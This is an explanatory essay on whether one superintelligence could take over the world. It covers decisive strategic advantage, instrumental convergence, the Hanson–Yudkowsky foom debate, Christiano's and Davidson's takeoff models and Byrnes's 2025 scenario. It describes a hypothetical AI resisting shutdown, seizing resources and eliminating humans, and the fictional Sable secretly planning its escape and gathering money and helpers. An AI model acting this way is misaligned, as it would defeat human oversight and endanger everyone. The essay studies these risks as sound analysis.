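# Could One Superintelligence Take Over? Sudden Takeoff, Decisive Strategic Advantage and the Alternatives

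## What the scenario claims

A superintelligence is an AI that reasons much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Researchers who study AI risk have long asked whether one such system could take control of the world. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the idea's history, credits the statistician I. J. Good, who noted in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing intelligent machines. Its successors would design still better ones, until people were far behind. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized Good's idea in the 1990s. From 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that the process might take only days or hours and could end in human extinction. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

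In the scenario that people now call "foom and doom", a small team is working on an unremarkable program. The team improves the way the program learns, and within a few weeks it is better than any human at science, planning, programming and persuasion. The rest of the world has barely changed in that time, no government has prepared, and no other laboratory has anything similar. The AI copies itself onto thousands of computers, acquires money and more machines, and before long no army or alliance could stop it. Every copy works toward the same goal, which has nothing to do with people, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Humans use energy and land that the AI could use to run computers, and they might try to switch it off, so it gets rid of them. It then uses everything within its reach to pursue that goal.

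Yudkowsky's early warnings had this general shape, and the researcher Steven Byrnes defended a version of it in 2025. The story joins four claims:

1. One project's AI jumps from unimpressive to superintelligent within days to months, while everyone else stays far behind.
2. That AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to dominate the world.
3. All copies of the AI pursue one and the same goal.
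4. The goal is indifferent to what happens to people.

Any one of these claims could be false while the others hold, and the future would look different in each case. But the claims affect how likely the others are. For example, a sharp jump makes a decisive advantage much more likely.

### A sharp jump inside one project

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. It may be sharp, lasting days to months, or smooth, lasting years to decades. "Foom" means a sharp takeoff inside one project while the rest of the world stays much the same. Not every sharp takeoff would be a foom, because several laboratories working from the same published method might all take off sharply in the same month.

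The speed of takeoff matters mainly because it affects the gap between competitors. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that a project wins outright if its abilities are far enough ahead of other projects', and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. If two projects follow the same path three months apart and takeoff lasts ten years, they are close to equal the whole way. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has a superintelligence while its rival still has a program of ordinary ability. The gap also depends on other factors, such as how quickly ideas leak between laboratories and whether a government steps in.

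Without a sharp jump, several projects would probably advance at a similar pace, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* concludes that none would then be likely to get far ahead. People would also have years of experience with weaker systems before strong ones arrived. But a smooth takeoff could still produce a single winner because, as Grace points out, a project that keeps growing faster than its rivals for long enough gains much the same lead as one that jumps.

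### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) on page 78 of *Superintelligence*. It means, in Grace's wording, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The level needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. Domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a ruler has to be safe from every attack that others can mount now or later.

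That difference matters if the claim about a DSA is wrong but the AI is still dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower threshold, "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI at that level might attack too early to win and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Or it might turn on its makers without aiming to rule the world, for example to gain enough freedom of action to defend itself against more powerful AIs.

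Having a DSA is also different from using it, and Bostrom asks separately whether a project will get one and whether it will then use it to take charge. He expects an AI to be more willing to use it than a group of humans would be. One of his reasons, reported in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, is that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources as much as the last would take the bet as soon as the odds were slightly better than even. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead makes willingness part of the definition of a DSA. On this view, a disease that killed 99 percent of humanity might give a DSA to a terrorist group, but would not give one to a democracy that could never bring itself to release it. Bostrom's usage is more convenient here because it allows for an AI that could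 take over but chooses not to.

An agent that uses its advantage to take permanent control creates what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could exist without any machine, for example as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another and can detect and punish those who break it. It could also contain many people and groups with different aims, as a liberal state does.

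A singleton may be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom finds the idea attractive because a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves, such as arms races. The danger is that no outside power could correct its mistakes. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Under a bad singleton, none of this would be possible, because nowhere would be outside its control.

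In a unipolar future, one dominant agent shapes the world. In a multipolar future, several agents share it and none can overrule the rest, which is roughly how states relate to one another now. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Part of his argument, which did not depend on AI, was that people have organised themselves into larger and larger units over history, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. He also said that cryptography could work against this trend because it makes central control harder.

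The holder of a DSA need not be an AI, so the world could end up with one ruler even if the superintelligence stayed obedient. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) divides expert opinion partly by who would hold the advantage. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to keep control of it and become able to disarm everyone else easily. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect its operators to lose control. A third, more varied camp expects AI to replace workers on a large scale without giving anyone the means to rule.

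Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), is a well-known statement of the dominance view, with the United States and China as the contenders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. A treaty body could also hold the advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a joint international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", under a treaty with strong punishments for countries that break away. The member countries' collective leadership would then hold the decisive strategic advantage, and could have gained it without any fighting.

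### One goal for every copy

The story refers to "the AI" in the singular, although by the end it is running on thousands of machines. Whether the copies are one agent or thousands depends on their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that it may make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final goals, the things they pursue for their own sake, than by their bodies or memories, because software can move between machines, duplicate itself and exchange skills. By that measure, a thousand copies are a single agent if they all aim to compute more digits of pi, but rivals if each aims to preserve itself.

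The jump need not lead to a takeover if the copies do not share a goal. Grace describes an AI whose copies can together do far more than the rest of humanity, but which has no DSA because the copies work for different parties. A company might sell the system to hundreds of organisations and adapt each version to the buyer's purposes. One kind of AI would then be everywhere, but its copies would be making decisions for much of society. She adds that this is the usual outcome for a new technology. How likely it is for AI depends on whether the versions really stay loyal to their different owners or still share an underlying goal.

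### A goal indifferent to people

If all the other claims are true and the goal the copies share is human welfare, the jump produces a benign singleton. Bostrom imagines that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security and a few other background conditions. Whether the scenario is a catastrophe therefore depends on the AI's goal, and the case for expecting a bad one rests on two ideas that Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will*.

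The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is equally useful for curing a disease and for counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The main objection is that real intelligence may not be neutral between goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. This is a strong point about animals but a weaker one against Bostrom, because his thesis covers all possible minds, including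 artificial ones with no evolutionary history. However, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini observe in their survey *Artificial Intelligence* that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually acquire, and that human intentions and training methods will probably narrow these down.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI that calculates pi will calculate more of it with more computers, and none if somebody turns it off. Much the same is true of an AI that makes paperclips or proves theorems. So Bostrom expects a wide range of advanced agents to try to stay in operation, keep their present goals from being altered, become more intelligent, and gather resources. Such an agent could have reason to act against people without hating them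 or having an instinct for survival, because humans might interfere with it, and because they and the things they live on consist of usable matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), makes the main objection to this argument. It says that showing power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it at any cost, just as most people could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it.

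Thorstad's bank customer holds back because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that cared about such things would hold back too, so the objection is strongest against the claim that training will produce an AI that lacks these concerns. Thorstad doubts that claim. He argues that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal fall far short of what a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. If an AI without these concerns did come about, his analogy would give much less reason to expect it to hold back.

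How much such an AI would do for the sake of power also depends on how much power it could get. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) studies this with decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices and chance events an agent faces. He proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its goals. One option may bring more money and another more allies, and which of them counts as more power depends on what the agent wants to do. In these situations, instrumental convergence predicts little. Tarsney finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers, whatever that is.

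An indifferent goal is therefore most dangerous when an AI has the prospect of a DSA. Among rivals of similar strength, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi may do best by keeping agreements and treating people well. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from such behaviour, because the AI would stop cooperating once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

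## The small project that outruns the world: Yudkowsky against Hanson, 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks about whether one project could jump ahead of the whole world, writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated the question again, live, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges in a book of more than 700 pages.

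At the live debate, Yudkowsky spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement". He pictured a team, much like the hopeful AI projects of the day, that would gain some deep new insights, add them to what other scientists had published, go down to its basement and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky said he had stolen the phrase from someone he did not name. Hanson immediately used it as a label for the view he was attacking.

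Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and both thought that growth might then become much faster. But Yudkowsky thought it likely that a single AI would outpace everything else on Earth within weeks or hours. Hanson thought the chance of this was small, though he said that somebody should be working on the scenario in case it was right.

### Tools that improve other tools

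Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that improve one another. Tool A makes better versions of tool B, B makes better versions of C, and C makes better versions of A. UberTool sells very little and keeps its main improvements to itself. It repeats this cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

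The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team followed that plan for years and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start on so powerful an invention, yet this one lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have made much difference, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

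Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI, because Engelbart's tools never changed the brains that were doing the inventing. Evolution built the human brain, people used their brains to develop science, and science taught them how to build bridges, but they never used that knowledge to redesign the brain. Suppose someone asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI finds one that improves on its own memory, it can install it and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky called this recursion. He thought it broke with all earlier history, in which evolution and then the human brain had done the designing while staying almost unchanged themselves.

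Yudkowsky did not think that the ability to rewrite itself was enough to give an AI runaway improvement. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code, but it gains perhaps 50 percent once and then never improves again. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, and some of the new rules led to further revisions before the process stalled. Yudkowsky compared such cases to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases, on average, 0.9994 more, so the reaction dies away. If each neutron releases 1.0006 more, the reaction grows about 400-fold in ten thousand rounds, although the pile looks almost the same. He expected programmers to improve an AI through ordinary research, with little help from the AI, until it crossed a similar threshold.

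Several things could quickly speed up an AI's self-improvement. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might break into poorly defended computers or rent many more, multiplying the effort going into its next improvement. Ordinary processors perform about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, so the right program, running on machines that already existed, might think far faster than a person. Above all, the AI might come to understand how to do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected the main jump at about that point. In 2011 he guessed that the field was about ten major insights away from a working design. A small team could conceivably find the last few before anyone else.

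### The growth equation

Yudkowsky explained the mathematics with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received grows in a straight line, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially, because each year's return depends on everything earned so far. He thought putting an AI's output back into the AI would change the curve at least as much, though he did not believe anyone could use such an equation to predict the actual course of a takeoff.

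Bostrom later gave the idea a general form in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once the AI does all the work, optimization power rises in proportion to its ability, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. A simple version is dI/dt = I^a, where I is ability, t is time in years and a measures how much improvements help produce further improvements. The table starts from an ability of 1.

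| Value of a | Recalcitrance as ability rises | Ability after six months | Ability after one year | First and second doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises with the square root of ability | 1.56 | 2.25 | 9.9 and 14.1 months |
| 1 | stays constant | 1.65 | 2.72 | 8.3 and 8.3 months |
| 2 | falls in proportion to ability | 2.00 | no finite value | 6 and 3 months |

With a = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the equation gives infinitely many doublings in a single year. A real AI would reach the limits of its hardware or of physics before then, and the equation would stop holding. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist but thought they were so far above the human brain that they didn't affect his argument.

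The value of a also determines what happens to a lead. If two projects follow the same curve a tenth of a year (about five weeks) apart and share nothing, the leader is always about 11 percent ahead when a = 1. When a = 0.5, its lead is 7 percent after a year and shrinking. When a = 2, the follower's ability is only 9 when the leader's reaches 100.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode. He thought anything in between would need exactly the right amount of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". In the simple equation, the keyhole is rather wide, because every value of a between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor runs away to infinity. If the process is slow enough, people could live through decades of it. His conclusion therefore needs evidence that the returns are much better than this range implies.

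Such evidence is hard to interpret. *Superintelligence* considers effort as well as results, and although computer chips have improved exponentially for decades, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that the effort put into improving them has grown exponentially too. In many industries, production doubles in less time than costs take to halve. Steady progress may then only mean that people keep working harder for it, even if each improvement is more difficult than the last. The same discussion adds that returns often diminish as people keep optimizing a system, and that a more intelligent mind may have to be more complex.

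### Trying to measure the returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the quarrel into a question that history could help answer. He asked how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether it can use that gain to improve itself further. He proposed that each side write down a curve for these returns and reject it if it would not have produced the history that actually happened. MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) mentions human evolution, Moore's law (the long exponential improvement of computer chips) and chess programs among the evidence that people had brought to the question.

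Yudkowsky had already used all of these in 2008. He treated natural selection as roughly constant in strength, so if each step up in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. It did not. The human brain also did not need to be a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. It is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of human weight. He inferred that evolution had not met steeply diminishing returns on the way to the human level. The 2013 paper is more careful about brain size. It treats the brain's growth as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more worth having, probably because the wiring had improved, rather than as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.

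Yudkowsky once questioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, an exchange that *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reproduces from the paper it answers. Kurzweil's graph marked the dates when a $1,000 computer would be as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky asked why all these dates lay on the past trend. People with unchanging brains had produced that trend, and he thought it would be odd if it continued at the same pace once much faster minds were doing the research.

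Chess shows how much returns can depend on the kind of mind. Programs that search through possible moves usually need many times more computing power for each further step up the rankings, while human players seem to rise in proportion to the hours they study. Yudkowsky thought this was because Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched the raw tree of moves, whereas Kasparov had learned the game's regularities. An AI somewhere between the two might need ten thousand times the computing power to improve ten times as fast, which Yudkowsky thought would still be quite a speedup.

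All this evidence is about minds being improved by something else, or about people improving something other than their own brains. We can infer little from it about whether a mind slightly above the human level would find the next step easy. Yudkowsky argued that it would, because human thinking has many visible flaws and a designer could go well beyond it merely by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Yudkowsky left the actual rate of return as an open problem.

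### Why the gains might stay in one place

Even very good returns would not let one project take over the world if it had to share them, but Yudkowsky thought that most improvements would be hard to share. Suppose two AIs run the same code and each sees an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages. Sharing is much harder if their designs also differ. In 2008, AI researchers could get a database of chess games, but hardly anyone took what another program had learned from those games and plugged it into a new one.

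The same barrier would apply to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for a rival with a different one. An AI clever enough to translate improvements between designs would probably be clever enough to do AI research, and by then, on Yudkowsky's account, the jump would already have started somewhere. He also said in 2011 that companies either published their research or kept it secret, and that he knew of no group of firms that shared discoveries among themselves while hiding them from everyone else. Hanson's counterexample was Silicon Valley, where a firm accepts that departing employees will take its secrets to neighbouring firms because it gets those firms' secrets in the same way.

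Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of many specialist AIs that are powerful only as a group. He thought that human skill at a job such as biological research depends on the whole mind, and that an AI able to take over that job could learn many others. An economy of narrow experts seemed to him as unlikely as a country that could manufacture only toasters. If he was right, a project would not need to buy its AI's missing abilities from others.

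Yudkowsky said his argument would work just as well if the jump took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson divided a mind into its architecture, or basic design, and its content, which is all the particular knowledge, routines and habits of attention it has accumulated. He thought that minds get most of their power from content. A planner could avoid many of New York's faults by building a new city in the desert, but few New Yorkers would move there, because a city's value comes from the millions of people doing particular things in it. Similarly, a beautifully designed AI that knew almost nothing would be far behind a world that knew a great deal.

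Hanson tried to estimate how good the design would have to be. If the world holds around ten billion people and the AI starts out well below the ability of one person, its ability has to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it can overpower everyone. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its ability would multiply it by only about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson knew of no evidence that so many deep insights would come so close together. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had mostly seen people rearrange old designs under new names. Yudkowsky disagreed with the calculation. He expected programmers to spend years bringing the AI to the critical point, after which it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to invent advanced nanotechnology, which would give it the rest of the power it needed.

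Hanson's historical argument starts from three occasions when growth suddenly became a hundred or more times faster: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The first humans displaced their closest competitors almost completely. Farming was more evenly shared, since early farmers took over some of the land while many of their neighbours copied them. Industry made Britain rich and powerful, but it spread widely and Britain needed trading partners. Hanson attributed this trend towards wider sharing to innovations leaking more easily, since German manufacturers could copy English mills but chimpanzees could not copy human language. Software companies hire each other's staff and follow common standards, so he expected AI innovations to leak easily too.

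Three events are a small sample, and Yudkowsky thought they were the wrong ones. He compared self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite comparison. Hanson replied in 2013 that he was not claiming a law of history. He wanted people to start from ideas that economists had tested on many cases of growth, and to be slow to trust new ideas that nobody had yet tested on more familiar cases.

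The example of the chimpanzee was harder for Hanson to answer. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain as humans, yet none has ever done any science, which looks like proof that a small change of design can have an enormous effect. Hanson answered that the change allowed people to pass on what they learned, and that their power came from the knowledge they then built up over thousands of generations. That fits the slow start of human history. But he was also conceding that a small change had once opened up a much faster way of improving, and he could only say that such changes had been very rare.

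Hanson's own favourite route to fast growth was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a copy of it as software instead of designing a mind. He guessed that once a project with a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Because there are not many ways to copy a brain, rivals would follow closely, and he could not see the leader being much more than a year ahead. The leader would soon start selling copies to do work, because the revenue would be irresistible. The whole economy could then grow very fast without any one project winning.

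Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted the last step. He argued that a government could take over the project, copy only loyal experts, and have millions of them working for the same cause at high speed. Hanson thought that copies would quarrel as twins do, and that companies seeking profit would choose people for their earning power. His reply is weakest on government control, the strongest part of Shulman's case, because a state that understood the stakes would not let a profit-seeking company choose whom to copy.

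In 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at Jane Street whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger part of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience voted before and after the debate. Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Most of the people who changed their minds seem to have ended up undecided.

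### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a smooth takeoff without assuming that progress comes from thousands of small pieces. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the economy and military power. By the time anyone had a superintelligence, its owner would face a world full of machines nearly as good.

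Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. People who expect a foom think weak AI will change the world less, and that the great change will come later and all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance.

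The argument fails if the slightly worse version is almost useless. A nuclear pile just below the threshold produces hardly any energy, and a chimpanzee's brain is only a little worse than a human's by many measures. Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas companies look hard for anything that makes a machine more useful and would probably find a valuable intermediate version. Byrnes expects someone to improve the slightly worse versions soon after they appear.

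World output is also a crude measure of AI progress. Because factories and regulations take years to change, an AI might gain the power to overrule people before economic growth speeds up. Christiano's test could then fail even if AI had improved steadily the whole time.

Gradual progress can still be fast. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* models the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's mental work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Davidson gave even odds that this would take less than three years, and about a 10 percent chance that it would take less than three months. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this with the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but very steep. In Davidson's model, progress speeds up because AI takes over AI research before it takes over most other work, which is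 the feedback loop Yudkowsky described, but running across a whole industry instead of inside one small project.

### The predictions against events to 2026

No small team has produced anything like the brain in a box. The leading AI systems come from a few very large companies, and training one takes a vast amount of computing power. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, and large language models fit that description well. The important ideas also spread between companies. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all of these models use, and competitors have since stayed within months of one another.

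Hanson was less accurate about how the machines would work. He expected brain emulations to come first, and in 2008 he still saw promise in Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having people type in facts. He called it "pure fantasy" that one could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Companies later built their best systems in nearly that way. He was partly right, because the data was mostly human writing and he had insisted that an AI would have to inherit the content of human culture. But a general method absorbed that content from text in months, with far less sharing between projects than he expected. Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that an AI would take what it needed from the Internet. He was also right about generality, since a single model now writes software, proves theorems and translates novels.

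Yudkowsky judged badly which methods would work. When somebody asked whether he was using neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, he answered "emphatically not". He thought that researchers had to understand intelligence before they could build it, and he mocked the plan to run the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain. That plan comes closer than any other in the debate to what AI companies later did.

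Yudkowsky had also written in advance that it would be to some degree a hit against his view if researchers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability without its being able to improve itself. He thought this unlikely, but something close to it happened. He also predicted that an AI would not rise smoothly past the level of a very smart human and keep going without an explosion. That prediction is still open, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

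Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect the feedback loop, but it has started in several rival companies, each with its own loop, rather than in one small project. People still direct much of the work, and each company depends on enormous supplies of chips. In Bostrom's formula, the AI supplies only part of the optimization power. The equation dI/dt = I^a describes a project only when its AI contributes most of the effort. Until then, even a high exponent a does not make intelligence grow explosively.

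Christiano's account of the path fits recent years best, since weaker systems came first, gained more than a billion users and attracted huge investments. His test, whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, is still undecided. The world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year that a four-year doubling requires. If superintelligence arrived within the next year or two, output might well double in one year without first having doubled in four. Christiano would then have been right that weaker systems would come first but wrong about how suddenly growth would speed up.

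### The scenario moves into a large company

Yudkowsky has changed the setting of his story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, a fictional AI called Sable belongs to a large company with many chips. Its makers have trained it by methods they do not understand, much as real companies train language models. They set it to work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and it uses some of that time to plan its escape. It does not become a superintelligence for a long while afterwards, because it avoids building a smarter successor that might not share its goals. Meanwhile, it gathers money, computers and human helpers.

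In this version, the AI is no longer built in a basement on a small budget, and it makes its bid for power before the steepest part of the takeoff. There is still a single AI whose makers have no idea what it has become. Reviewers disagreed about how much of the old argument remains. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its central claim, that people will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, still relies on a sudden jump that the authors hardly defend. If AI improves gradually, Collier argued, people can learn from many weaker systems before they meet a dangerous one.

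Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the book's argument does not depend on a foom. He argued that however gradual the progress, there will be a first time that an AI is strong enough to win if it turns against people, and nobody can rehearse that safely. Harms is right that a slow takeoff does not remove this moment, but Collier's point still matters for how dangerous it would be. After a smooth rise, the last system people had tested would be only slightly weaker than the one they faced, so what they had learned from it would be more likely to hold than after a sharp jump, when the gap would be much larger.

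## A brain-like algorithm on a few chips: Byrnes's scenario of 2025

Steven Byrnes kept the basement setting that Yudkowsky dropped when he moved his story to a large company. Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, published two linked essays in June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a small group with little hardware could turn an obscure research project into a superintelligence within two years. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this AI would not care whether people lived or died unless someone first made a new discovery.

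Byrnes thinks large language models (LLMs), the current kind of AI, will never reach superintelligence, and most of his scenario follows from that. He guessed that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed and saw LLMs as on a smooth path to it.

### An undiscovered way of learning

To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Byrnes's standard, an AI would have to be able to write a business plan, found the company and bring its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help. Groups of people do such things with no help from any other species, whereas the LLMs of 2025 needed people to set their tasks and keep the larger project on track. Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, while most researchers expected more computing power and engineering to close the gap. To get an LLM to run a restaurant, he says, developers would collect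 emails and files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, whereas a person can open a restaurant without either.

Byrnes believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a way of learning far more powerful than the one LLMs use. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes takes it to be more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else from experience. The instructions for building it must be short, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Evolution also had little time to change these instructions after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this design, which evolved on the African savannah, enabled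 humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on these theories have no practical use. Byrnes infers that nobody has found the right theory yet, since anyone who had it could run it as a program that thinks as well as a person. He calls such a program "brain-like AGI". It would learn by the same principles as the brain but need not have human feelings. Unlike the emulations that Hanson expected, it could be made without scanning a brain.

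One objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, somebody might already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for long once they are possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, which still had no proof in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He thinks a proof might be elegant but hard to find, and that the same could be true of the brain's algorithm.

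### How few chips, and how little time

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hardware needed to train a human-level AI from scratch | about one consumer graphics chip |
| Length of a training run, from a random start to adult human level | a couple of weeks, on ten or so data-centre chips |
| Research needed to get from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
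| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Groups able to train a superintelligence once the method is known | tens of thousands |
| Arrival of the new kind of AI | probably in 5 to 25 years |

Byrnes calls the new kind of AI "clearly relevant" once it is doing impressive intellectual work that LLMs cannot do, or once many people see it as a path to AGI in the near future. He contrasts his 30 person-years with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which, by his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

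Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that went into the LLMs of 2022, and he measures this against GPT-4, whose training took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for two weeks at 40 percent of their top speed, perform about 5×10²¹ operations, about 4,000 times fewer than GPT-4 needed. His figures are therefore roughly consistent with each other. A reader of the essay estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3×10²³ operations, about 60 times as many as those ten chips would perform. That much computation cost only around $200,000 in 2025, so a very large number of groups could afford the training even if Byrnes's estimate were 60 times too low.

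Governments could do little about so many groups. Tracking the largest data centres would help only slightly, because the important work would be small experiments by researchers who publish their methods online. Byrnes fears that campaigns against LLMs may even help these researchers, who can present their approach as the safer alternative.

Low hardware needs would also let the AI manage without people sooner. An AI that killed everyone who runs power stations and chip factories would normally destroy itself too. But if human-level AI needs as little hardware as Byrnes thinks, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies, which he expects could rebuild what they needed.

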